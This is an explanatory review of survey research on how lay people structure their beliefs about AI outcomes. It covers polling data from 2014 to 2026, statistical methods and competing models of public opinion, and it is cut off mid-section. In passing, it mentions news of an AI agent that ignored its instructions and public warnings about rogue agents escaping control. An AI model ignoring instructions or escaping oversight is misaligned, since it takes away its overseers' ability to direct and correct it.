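# How Lay People Structure Their Beliefs About AI Outcomes: The Survey Evidence

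## What the surveys ask and where opinion stands

Research on lay beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI) examines what people without specialist training expect the technology to bring, good or bad, for themselves and society. Pollsters, universities and companies have surveyed the public on this for over a decade. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. News reports of such work usually give one percentage, the topline, such as the share of adults who say they are worried. Some researchers instead study belief structure, which is how beliefs fit together across a population and within one person's mind. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the simple bar charts people associate with polling reflect this structure poorly, and that researchers still do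 not agree on how to model attitudes after almost a century of studying them.

Two hypothetical Americans, Ruth and Daniel, both tell a pollster they are "very concerned" that AI could threaten human survival. Ruth is a bookkeeper who expects software to take her job and sees little in AI that would make up for it. When she hears "human survival", she thinks of a government or a terrorist group using AI to build a weapon. Daniel uses AI every day and expects it to speed up medical cures and help his daughter at school. He worries that some future system will act on its own and escape human control.

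*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on September 30, 2026, found that 73% of American adults are very or somewhat concerned about this threat. Ruth and Daniel both belong to the 73%, so that figure alone does not distinguish them, but another question in the poll partly does. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction. A majority as large as 73% must include people from both groups, who might want quite different things done about AI and would probably react differently to the same news story.

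### Three questions about structure

The word "structure" covers three separate questions, which are easy to run together.

The number of people who give each answer shows whether the population splits into camps. If answers cluster at two separate points with few between them, the distribution is bimodal. If they spread out from a single peak, people differ by degree, and there is no natural place to divide the worried from the unworried.

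A chart of a population's answers can be misleading about whether individuals expect only extreme outcomes. Suppose every adult in a country thought AI had an even chance of ending poverty or ending civilisation, and no chance of anything in between. Asked for an overall verdict, they might all say "mixed". The chart would then have a single peak in the middle, and the country would look moderate even though everyone in it expected an extreme outcome. Conversely, a country can divide into two hostile camps whose members all expect fairly modest effects. To find out what individuals expect, researchers have to ask each person how likely they think each of several outcomes is, from very bad to very good.

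Topline results don't show whether a person's views on different issues are related, such as whether fearing for one's job helps predict one's opinion of AI in hospitals. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, and 34% thought AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives. Those shares add up to 107%, so at least 7% of adults must hold both views, and as many as 34% could. Among people who are hopeful about daily life, the share who are also worried about survival could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth to all of them.

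### The methods, on eight invented people

To help explain the main methods, the table gives made-up fear and hope scores for Ruth, Daniel and six others, from 0 (none) to 10 (a great deal).

| | Fear of job loss | Fear of extinction | Hope for medicine | Hope for schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Carl | 8 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Nina | 2 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Tom | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Grace | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
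| Daniel | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Walt | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Jo | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In every column the average is 5, a score that nobody gave. Four people gave a 1 or 2 and four gave an 8 or 9, so each column is bimodal. Real answers to general questions tend to be less divided. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 US adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society. The shares on its five-point scale, from least to most risky, were 2.9%, 11.5%, 37.0%, 28.7% and 19.9%. The answers have a single peak at "somewhat risky" and lean heavily towards more risk. Answers about benefits to society had a sharper peak, with 49.5% at "somewhat beneficial" and under 8% at either end. These results count against a public split into two camps, though not very strongly, because a mild middle option on a short scale attracts people who are unsure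 as well as people who hold a middling view, and because the survey asked about risk in general rather than catastrophe.

The shape also depends on how the pollster combines the answers. Many polls ask whether a person is more concerned than excited about AI, which amounts to asking for hope minus fear. If we subtract the average of each person's two fears from the average of their two hopes, Ruth and Carl score −7, Nina and Tom score +7, and the other four score 0. The tallest peak is now in the middle, where Grace and Daniel, who have strong hopes and strong fears, are grouped with Walt and Jo, who hardly care. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, from October 2025, reports that across 25 countries a median of 42% said they were equally concerned and excited, 34% were more concerned, and 16% were more excited. The 42% could be mostly people with strong feelings both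 ways, like Daniel, or mostly people who hardly care, like Walt.

Correlation is the usual measure of whether answers to two questions go together. It runs from −1 (people high on one are low on the other) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (people high on one are high on the other). In the table, fear of job loss and fear of extinction correlate at 0.96. Fear of job loss and hope for medicine correlate at 0, so knowing how much someone worries about work doesn't help predict what they expect from medicine. Without the last four people, the correlation between fear of job loss and hope for medicine falls to −0.96. Everyone else's answers are the same, but the group no longer includes people who feel both strongly or neither strongly.

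Correlation doesn't depend on how extreme the answers are. If all eight people moved their answers three quarters of the way towards 5, every score would fall between 4 and 6, but every correlation would stay the same. Two fears can therefore be strongly correlated even if nobody is very afraid.

Factor analysis is a way to find the smallest number of underlying dimensions that would account for all the correlations together. The full table gives two, one behind both fears and one behind both hopes, and in the simplest version of the calculation they cover 98% of the variation in the scores. A researcher chooses the names "fear" and "hope" after seeing which questions go with which dimension. Each named dimension is a construct, which Dreksler and colleagues define as an abstract characteristic, such as trust, that nobody can observe directly but that researchers can measure through specific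 questions.

If we include only the first four people, one dimension from fearful to hopeful is enough to describe them. But finding one strong dimension doesn't tell us whether a population is split into two opposed camps or spread evenly between them, since both produce the same result. To distinguish them, we have to look at the shape of the distribution.

Latent class analysis groups people, whereas factor analysis groups questions. The researcher assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers, and estimates how large each group is and how likely its members are to give each answer. The groups are good if, once you know a person's group, their answer to one question doesn't help you predict their answer to another. The table sorts eight people into four groups: fearful, hopeful, both and neither. A real analysis needs at least hundreds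 of people and gives each one a probability of belonging to each group. To choose the number of groups, the researcher repeats the calculation with two, three, four and so on, and keeps the version that fits best after a penalty for extra groups.

The method will usually produce groups whether or not the population has any. If answers vary smoothly from unworried to very worried, it is likely to divide them into something like low, medium and high. So when a consultancy reports that the public contains five segments, the first thing to check is whether the segments differ in kind or only in level.

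None of this captures the first difference between Ruth and Daniel. Their scores for extinction are nearly the same (8 and 9), but she has a weapon in mind and he has a system out of control. Researchers can only learn this by letting them talk. In a mental-model interview, researchers first draw an expert account of a risk as a diagram of causes and effects. For loss of control over AI, the diagram might start with how developers train a system, go on to what the system can reach and do, and end with the ways people could fail to correct it. Researchers then interview lay people one at a time, starting with very open prompts to avoid suggesting answers, and compare what each person says with the diagram. They note which links the person has, which are missing and which the person has added. A larger survey can then estimate how common each belief is.

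The method suits hazards that experts broadly agree on, such as radon gas in houses. AI experts disagree about parts of the diagram, including how likely a loss of control is and what it would look like. A belief may be missing from one expert's account but central to another's, so an interviewer who marks it as a mistake is siding with the first expert.

### Opinion in late 2026

Americans are much more negative than positive about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 38% were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026)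 reports that 64% of them said AI is developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans chose "too quickly".

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, quotes the survival question in full: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser takes the result to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk. That is fair as long as "risk" can be very small. "Could potentially" is a low bar, and a person may be concerned about something they think has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The poll also followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, so the subject was fresh in people's minds. The result shows that most Americans do not dismiss the possibility, but it doesn't measure how likely they think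 it is.

The evidence that opinion leans negative overall is stronger, because it does not rest on one question. Roser compared five recent random-sample surveys of the US and found more negative than positive answers in each, although the shares changed with the wording. In one of them, conducted by Pew Research Center in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle option. The ratio of concerned to excited respondents rose from about two to one in 2021, when Pew first asked, to more than five to one in 2026, so a figure from two or three years ago is a poor guide to current opinion. Strong opinions are also mostly negative. In an Ipsos survey from October 2026, 17% called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2% called it "extremely good". If the public does divide into enthusiasts and doomsayers, the two groups are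 therefore very unequal in size.

People also judge society's prospects separately from their own. In the October 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues, 48.6% of respondents chose one of the two highest points on the scale for risk to society, but only 24.1% did so for risk to themselves. Answers to a question about "AI" that doesn't specify who might gain or lose will mix these two judgments.

### Differences between regions

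Opinion of AI is less positive in the United States than in most other countries surveyed. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported for the polling company Gallup that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, though worry is high in Western ones. According to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026), positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) lists the three exceptions as the United States, Egypt and Palestine. The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry. In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

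Individuals who use AI more generally trust it more and worry less, yet several rich countries with many daily users are among the most worried. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West". Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist behind the study, told Gault that the data cannot show whether use makes people comfortable or comfortable people choose to use it. He also suggested that where stress is already high, some of the bad feeling may have little to do with AI.

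Other surveys show the same broad regional pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which brings together several large international polls, ranks Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic, with lower expectations in North America and Europe. But in YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, Indonesians were more likely than people in any other market to describe themselves as cautious, at 34%.

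Pew's survey of 37 countries gives a much gloomier picture than Gallup's because Pew asked about AI's effect on employment, while Gallup asked how people feel about AI. Pew questioned more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026 (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). More of them expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them (Silver, Wike and colleagues, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026), and concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. People in much of the world seem to like AI and also expect it to destroy jobs. However, the two surveys had different respondents, so they cannot prove that the same individuals think both things.

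All this limits how widely findings about structure can be generalized. The research that Dreksler and colleagues reviewed comes mainly from North America and Europe, especially the United States and Britain, and they advise against applying it elsewhere. If Americans who had one fear about AI turned out to have most of the others too, that would be no reason to expect the same pattern in Jakarta.

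### What each view predicts

Researchers and commentators have described the structure of these beliefs in five main ways, and each leads to predictions that surveys can check.

- People hold either a hopeful picture of the future with AI or a frightening one, so answers should bunch at both ends of the scale and strong fear should go with weak hope.
- People differ only in how worried they are, so answers should spread out around one peak, and anyone who worries more than average about scams should also worry more than average about jobs and extinction.
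- People judge AI issue by issue, so what someone thinks of AI in medicine should be a poor guide to what they think of it in hiring or in war.
- Many people have strong hopes and strong fears at the same time, so when pollsters ask about each separately, a large group should score high on both.
- Many people have no settled view and put together an answer when they hear the question, so answers should shift with the wording, the order of the questions and the week's news.

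Some of these descriptions can be true together. Fears could all rise and fall along one scale while hopes vary independently of them, in which case the second and fourth descriptions would each be right about some of a person's beliefs. A single result can also fit rival descriptions. We would expect weak correlations between issues if people judge each issue on its merits, but careless or improvised answers also weaken correlations. Researchers can tell which explanation is right by asking the same people again some weeks later. If Ruth still approves of AI in medicine and objects to it in hiring, she has a separate opinion on each. If her answers have swapped and she can't say why, she may not have had an opinion on either issue.

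## The view that people hold two opposed pictures of AI

Some researchers think lay people mostly understand AI through two ready-made pictures. In the tool picture, AI is an objective, well-meant device that does what people ask, faster and more accurately than they could. In the takeover picture, AI is a rival that keeps improving until it replaces people or rules them. Each picture includes its own forecast, so if this view is right, we should be able to predict much of what someone expects from AI from the picture they have in mind.

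There is fairly good reason to expect two pictures of AI rather than many, because both depend on who is in control. A machine that can do all our work would be very useful if it obeyed us and disastrous if it didn't, so a storyteller can turn one picture into the other by changing that one fact. Control can also be partial, but that makes a less interesting story. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report on four workshops with more than 150 experts, offers some support for this emphasis on control. Control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in the subtitles of films about AI, and it also mattered to members of the public who discussed machine learning with scientists.

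### What Americans took for granted in interviews

The most detailed evidence for the two pictures comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies public understanding of social issues and advises campaigners on how to discuss them. In *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, Conklin, L’Hôte and colleagues (2021) concluded that cultural mindsets incline Americans either to see AI "in a virtuous light" or to assume that it is competing with people and working towards a takeover.

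According to the methods supplement to *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI*, the FrameWorks Institute began with experts, as in a mental-model interview. Its team questioned 11 researchers and advocates, mainly about predictive algorithms, which are programs that use past data to estimate what will happen next. In October 2020 the team interviewed 25 members of the public over Zoom for about two hours each. The interviewers asked open questions about technology and AI, let people steer the conversation, and then turned to two of three fields (policing, child welfare and health care). The team searched the transcripts for unstated assumptions and generally reported only those that appeared in a large majority of the interviews.

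People described technology as a product of science and numbers, free of the emotions that distort human judgement, and compared computers and phones to spoons and hammers. They assumed its makers meant well. Few worried about surveillance when its purpose was to catch criminals or child abusers, and one person suggested implanting chips in children at risk so that social workers could watch them at all hours. But people also assumed that AI never stops improving, and reasoned that machines must therefore overtake humans eventually. Someone can reach the takeover picture this way without believing any particular film.

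Conklin and colleagues list five obstacles to public understanding:

- **AI as innovation.** People use "AI" to mean any impressive new gadget, such as a Fitbit, and overlook the search engines and social media feeds they use every day.
- **AI as a mystery.** People know that data goes in and answers come out, but not what happens in between, and some think of prediction as a kind of fortune-telling.
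- **AI versus humans.** People ask whether machines will replace humans and give little thought to how the two work together.
- **AI as a consumer product.** People put unequal effects down to money, with smart gadgets for the rich and cheap automated care for the poor.
- **Bad actors, not rigged systems.** People blame harm on ill-intentioned users, so they see less need for rules about how companies design AI.

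The main objection to both pictures, AI as an objective tool and AI as a rival, is that they leave out the people who make decisions about AI. Suppose a police force predicts where crime will happen using a program that someone chose to train on arrest records. The records may be accurate, but if police arrest Black people more often because of racism, the program will keep sending patrols to Black neighbourhoods. Someone who sees AI as an objective tool will probably blame a bad result on a glitch or a dishonest user, while someone who sees it as a rival will wonder whether it is going to replace the police. Neither has much reason to ask who chose the data or what the company that built the program stood to gain.

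That is a fair criticism of the two pictures, but the list of obstacles depends on which experts were consulted, as does any comparison with an expert account of AI. FrameWorks consulted people who worked on the social effects of algorithms, and it treated talk of takeover as a distraction. The takeover picture was also less prominent than the summary suggests. According to Conklin and colleagues, people thought of Alexa and Fitbit more readily than of robots taking over. The interviews also took place two years before ChatGPT was released.

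### Four hopes and four fears in Britain

Twenty-five interviews can't show how common a belief is. The best early source for that is *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), which surveyed 1,078 people in the UK. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal had already reviewed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They sorted the hopes and fears they found into four matching pairs, such as the hope for a life free of work and the fear of becoming redundant.

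Respondents who had heard of AI saw eight statements in random order, with no labels marking them as hopes or fears. They rated how they felt about each statement and how likely it was to come true, both on ten-point scales. The table combines the three points at each end of a scale and lists each hope just before its paired fear.

| What AI might do | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
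| Ease: make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence: replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Dominance: strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising: enable computers to become more powerful than us | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| Gratification: become the perfect friend | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
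| Alienation: please us so well that we prefer it to people | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Immortality: transform medicine so that we could live forever | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity: make us more machine than human | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

Both pictures were familiar. Of the respondents, 53% had come across the idea that AI would make life easier, and 44% the idea that computers would become more powerful than humans. Almost twice as many thought the second idea likely as unlikely. However, computers could become more powerful than humans without turning against anyone, and some people may have been thinking of speed or memory, so the 30% is not the share who expected a takeover.

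Cave and colleagues classed smarter weapons and a perfect friend as hopes, but both worried more people than they excited. They think many respondents saw the same scenario behind a hope and its matching fear. The promise of a perfect friend, for example, may have made them think of lonely people talking to machines. If so, the hopeful and fearful pictures are closely connected in people's minds. The researchers also consider a simpler explanation for the response to weapons, which is that people may not trust their own military with them.

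Depending on the statement, 41% to 59% of respondents were neither strongly excited nor strongly concerned. The likelihood ratings also seem to depend on how large a change a statement describes. "Ease" would come true if computers did a few more chores, whereas "immortality" requires an end to death, so the gap between their ratings (48% and 19%) is weak evidence of which picture people prefer.

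The survey also asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of 622 answers, 42% gave a plausible definition, such as computers that learn or make decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. Some gave a reaction instead of a definition, including 36 who gave short expressions of anxiety such as "scary" or "creepy". Cave and colleagues point out that a person can know that AI is a sort of thinking computer and still hold extreme views about what such computers will do.

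### How stories could supply the pictures

The Royal Society traces stories about intelligent machines back to the *Iliad*, in which golden attendants faithfully serve the god Hephaestus. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", the machines destroy their masters. Most people have seen such stories on screen. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% had seen none of several films about AI. News coverage has often been more hopeful. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found that 55% of coverage from March to October 2020 presented AI as social progress and 33% as a Pandora's box, a source of dangers that nobody can contain. People may therefore have got much of their frightening picture of AI from films and much of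 their hopeful one from journalists.

A film can influence what people imagine without changing what they expect. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student thought would really happen.

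The students did picture both good and bad futures, but the bad ones were vivid and often came straight from films. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand ("Like the Matrix!") and trusted the interviewer to fill in the rest. Some had never seen the films they mentioned and knew the plots from jokes and conversation. The good futures were much vaguer, had no storyline, and mostly involved better health care or robots that wash the dishes.

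Few of the students believed that plot. Two of the 60 thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most thought it exaggerated a real problem, and they tended to put anything resembling the films 100 to 200 years away. Half of the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, and half in 2024 and 2025. In the later interviews, the students relied less on films and more on their own experience of tools like ChatGPT. The sample is small and unusually educated, but it shows how a person could describe a robot uprising in detail without expecting one.

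The evidence that films directly make people afraid of AI is weak. Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again about six months later. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely than others to describe AI as either social progress or a Pandora's box, and viewing on its own didn't predict any change in their support for AI. The University of Delaware, where Brewer works, reported in 2020 that 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more effort to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch it. That gap probably reflects who likes science fiction, because viewing had no clear relation to support once Brewer and colleagues allowed for education, reliance on technology and other differences.

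How often people mention fiction also depends on what researchers ask. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI, only 14 of the 622 answers mentioned fiction. When Brewer and colleagues asked for the first thing that came to mind, 11% of respondents mentioned it. In Budapest, 50 of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted during the interview. The studies differ in other ways too, but perhaps people turn to films mainly when asked to picture the future, so researchers who ask them to do this will tend to find utopias and dystopias.

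### From a culture's pictures to a person's beliefs

Even if a culture offers only two pictures of AI, the same person may hold both. The FrameWorks Institute defines a cultural model as a way of thinking available to everyone in a culture, though people use different models at different times. In many of its interviews, people used conflicting models of the same issue, usually relying on one more than the other.

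The FrameWorks method makes this overlap almost unavoidable. If the team reports only assumptions that appear in a large majority of interviews, and two of them conflict, most people must hold both. For example, if each appeared in 80% of interviews, at least 60% of interviewees would have used both.

Daniel, the hypothetical American who uses AI every day and fears that a future system will escape control, thinks of AI as a tool when he helps his daughter with her homework and as a rival when he reads about an agent that ignored its instructions. An interviewer might classify him either way, depending on when they called. To show that people fall into two camps, researchers would need to find that people keep the same picture across different situations, or that their answers about extreme outcomes form two peaks.

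Without prompting, most people mention neither picture. In the March 2020 survey by Brewer and colleagues, 9% of respondents described AI in terms of social progress and 13% in terms of a Pandora's box, so at least 78% did neither. The Pandora's box answers included worries about jobs and privacy, and only 56 people, or 3% of the sample, mentioned the end of the world or a takeover. Nearly half gave general answers like "robots" or "computers". Some who wrote "robots" may have had the Terminator in mind, but we can't tell from a one-word answer.

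People who did mention one of the pictures differed slightly in their support for AI, in the expected direction. On a scale from 0 to 4, those who mentioned social progress scored 0.39 points higher than otherwise similar people, and those who mentioned a Pandora's box scored 0.26 points lower. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention each picture. This fits the idea that one audience picks up both pictures, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that there are two audiences that each hear only one.

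### Two pictures or many

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, let people choose their own pictures of AI by asking them to complete the sentence "AI is like...". They recruited about 1,000 Americans a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After removing answers that looked as if a chatbot had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors.

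To sort the answers, the researchers used a language model to convert each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A program then grouped answers with similar numbers into 50 clusters, which the team merged by hand into 20. The most common metaphors were a tool such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Others included a child, a teacher, a genie and a god. The total of 20 partly reflects the team's judgement, since a team that expected two families of metaphor could have kept merging.

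The metaphors people use for AI don't divide neatly into tools and rivals. About 31% of the answers compare AI to tools, search engines, computers or libraries. Metaphors of AI taking over are much less common. Some of the robot answers refer to the Terminator, but only 57 people, or 0.5%, compared AI to a thief that takes people's work and livelihoods. Some metaphors express both hope and fear, such as the tame wolf that is "really cool but has potential to be dangerous".

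Cheng and colleagues found that people who gave more human-like metaphors for AI tended to trust it slightly more. We would expect the opposite if people saw AI as either an impersonal tool or a rival. Many of the human-like metaphors were friendly ones, such as teachers, friends and assistants, which fit neither picture. The share of metaphors that were human-like rose by 34% during the study.

The study has two weaknesses as a test of the two-picture view. The researchers measured how warm a metaphor was by comparing the numbers that represented it with those for lists of warm and cold words. This can give odd results, such as rating "Shoddy thief" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. The finding that Americans generally saw AI as warm is therefore less certain than the finding that their metaphors varied. The more serious weakness is that participants had to give a metaphor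 for how AI works. Their answers show that people have many pictures of what AI is, but are much weaker evidence of what people expect it to bring. Someone who expects AI to take over one day might still compare today's chatbots to a search engine.

A person's choice of metaphor also predicted their attitude only modestly. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey together explained 12% of the variation in trust. The choice among the 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness added 6% more. The rare "thief" metaphor was one of the more informative, because the people who chose it were notably less trusting of AI and less willing to use it.

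## The view that people differ only in how worried they are

How people picture AI predicts their attitudes only modestly, so a simpler description may do better. Perhaps each person has a general level of worry about AI that largely determines their answers about any particular danger. If so, Ruth, the bookkeeper who expects software to take her job, would also worry more than most people about scams and armed drones, even if she had never thought much about either.

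Under this view, almost everyone could still worry more about scams than about people falling in love with chatbots, as long as those who worried more than others about scams also tended to worry more than others about chatbot romance.

### Sixteen concerns and one factor

The most direct evidence comes from an October 2025 survey of 403 people in the United States by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research and online tools about decision-making. Travis M. explains in *Study Report* that the team searched the internet for worries about AI and settled on 16. They included job losses, plagiarism, autonomous weapons, superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything) and the possibility that AI might suffer. Participants saw the worries one at a time in random order and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Before rating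 each one, 200 participants read a one-sentence definition, and the other 203 also read a longer description with examples.

All 120 pairs of the sixteen questions correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.48. At that correlation, if Ruth's rating for job losses is one point above average, the best guess is that her rating for scams is about half a point above average, assuming both sets of ratings are equally spread out. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the people who worry more than average about one danger also worry more than average about another, compared with half if there were no correlation.

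A single answer is therefore a poor guide to any other, accounting for only about 23% of the variation in it (0.48 squared). But averaging several answers tends to cancel out their individual quirks. If all 120 correlations were exactly 0.48, the average of a person's other 15 ratings would account for about 45% of the variation in the sixteenth. This improvement is the main reason to think of people as having a general level of concern.

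Travis M.'s factor analysis also found one dominant factor, covering about 50% of the variation in the ratings. This result largely restates the correlations between the questions, though he treats it as separate evidence. Each of the 16 questions counts as one unit of variation. If every correlation is 0.48, the strongest factor covers 1 + (15 × 0.48) = 8.2 of the 16 units, or 51%.

The factor analysis does rule out one alternative, that the worries form two largely separate groups. Suppose the questions fell into two blocks of eight, with correlations of 0.8 within each block and 0.2 between them. The average correlation would still be 0.48 and the strongest factor would still cover 51% of the variance, but a second factor would cover another 31%. In the Clearer Thinking results, the first factor is far larger than any other, so the worries don't seem to divide this way.

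Travis M. gave each person a score by averaging their 16 ratings. The median was 2.63, between "somewhat" and "moderately" concerned, and 75% of people scored above 2. About a quarter therefore scored between 2 and 2.63, just above the middle of the scale. If people were split into two opposed camps, few would score there. These figures fit a population whose concern varies by degree, though they can't rule out a small second peak elsewhere in the distribution.

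Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most. Superintelligence came thirteenth, and AI suffering came last, as the only concern with an average below 2. Even so, people who worried more about superintelligence tended to worry more about every other danger on the list. That is hard to square with the idea that fear of a takeover belongs to a separate group with its own picture of the future. (Whether making someone more afraid of extinction would change their other worries is a different question, which only an experiment can answer.)

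The longer descriptions raised the average rating by 0.14 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. People may already have had a settled level of worry, or, as Travis M. suggests, they may have been too worried for more detail to matter. The short definitions were also fairly alarming. The one for misinformation, for example, mentioned damage to public trust and democracy.

### The other half of the variation

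The general factor accounts for half the variation. Some of the other half is probably real opinion about particular issues. More conservative participants, for example, were slightly less worried than others about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and discrimination (−0.16), but no less worried about AI overall. Some of it must also be noise, such as a tired participant choosing 3 when they would have chosen 2 an hour earlier.

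This view depends heavily on how much of the variation in answers is lasting opinion and how much is noise. Suppose the team had repeated the survey a month later and the general level of worry had stayed the same. If answers to the same question correlated at 0.7, about 30% of the variation would be noise and about 20% would be lasting opinion on the particular issue. If they correlated at only 0.5, there would be no lasting issue-specific opinion, and it would be almost literally true that people differ only in how worried they are.

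### Why people might have one level of worry

Cultural theory, which Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky set out in 1982, traces people's fears to their worldviews, or general ideas about how society should work. Someone with an egalitarian worldview may see AI mainly as a way for a few companies to gain power over everyone else. They would then see job losses, surveillance and inequality as examples of the same wrong, and if they worried about one, they would have reason to worry about all three.

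Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, believe they have found worry spreading between quite different hazards. They used an August 2024 Pew survey that asked 5,255 American adults about both AI and local driving. They sorted people into four groups by their answers about AI. The groups differed mostly in how worried they were, although Rafe and colleagues reject the idea of a single continuum. The two groups most worried about AI also took speeding, drunk driving and drivers' phone use most seriously. The differences were small. The most and least worried groups were about a quarter of a point apart on a three-point scale for phone use.

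However, the survey did not measure worldviews, and cultural theory predicts that people with different worldviews will fear different things, not that worry will spread to everything. Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, found this pattern among 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. Concern about racial injustice correlated at 0.59 with egalitarianism and −0.41 with individualism, while concern about a foreign attack correlated at −0.15 with egalitarianism and 0.36 with individualism. If worldviews explained the link between worry about AI and worry about driving, we might expect some road hazards to worry the people who were relaxed about AI. None did, so a general tendency to worry seems the more likely explanation.

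Sjöberg's other results support the same explanation. Worldviews accounted for about 9% of the variation in concern about social problems, and only 3% of the variation in how people rated 51 technological and environmental risks. He then predicted each risk rating from the person's average ratings of the other risks and of social problems, their trust in officials, and their dissatisfaction with everyday life. These measures together accounted for 48% of the variation, while trust alone accounted for only about 3%. Adding worldviews raised the total by less than one percentage point. "Some people are worried about virtually all risks, others about almost none," Sjöberg says in Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*.

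That 48% is close to the 45% that a person's other AI worries would account for in the Clearer Thinking survey. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the similarity suggests that much of the "general concern about AI" factor may have little to do with AI. Researchers could check this by also asking people about unrelated dangers, such as floods and food poisoning. If people who were equally worried about those still differed consistently in their worries about AI, they would have a level of concern specific to AI.

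Sjöberg concluded that cultural theory is simply wrong, but one small study with one set of questions cannot justify that conclusion. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* describes several competing ways to interpret and test the theory. Worldviews also seem to have some influence on opinions of AI. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, based on a survey of 3,524 American adults, lists individualism and egalitarianism among the important influences, alongside general risk aversion and scepticism about technology. Risk aversion and scepticism would more naturally produce a single scale, because they should push all of a person's answers in the same direction.

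People may also answer unfamiliar questions about AI by drawing on their general feeling about it. Few people have a considered view on AI in the courts, for instance, but most can tell whether they like the idea. If they answer this way, people who like AI should rate its risks as low and its benefits as high, even though a technology can be both risky and useful.

In a German study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios about what AI might do. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a set of 71. People who gave higher average ratings of risk tended to give lower average ratings of benefit, and this link was much stronger among the public (a correlation of −0.64) than among the experts (−0.30). The design may explain part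 of the link, because someone who happened to get mostly bad scenarios would report high risks and low benefits however they felt about AI in general. But the experts' scenarios were drawn in the same way, so chance can't easily explain the difference between the two groups. Non-experts seem to rely more on an overall feeling about AI.

These explanations lead to different predictions about hope. If a general feeling about AI affects every answer, people who worry more about AI should also be less hopeful about it. But if some people worry more about everything, a worrier could still expect AI to cure diseases, as Daniel does.

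### Other reasons the answers might agree

Some people choose high ratings whatever the question, and others keep to the middle. In the Clearer Thinking survey, a higher rating meant more worry on all 16 questions, so habits like these would raise every correlation despite the random order.

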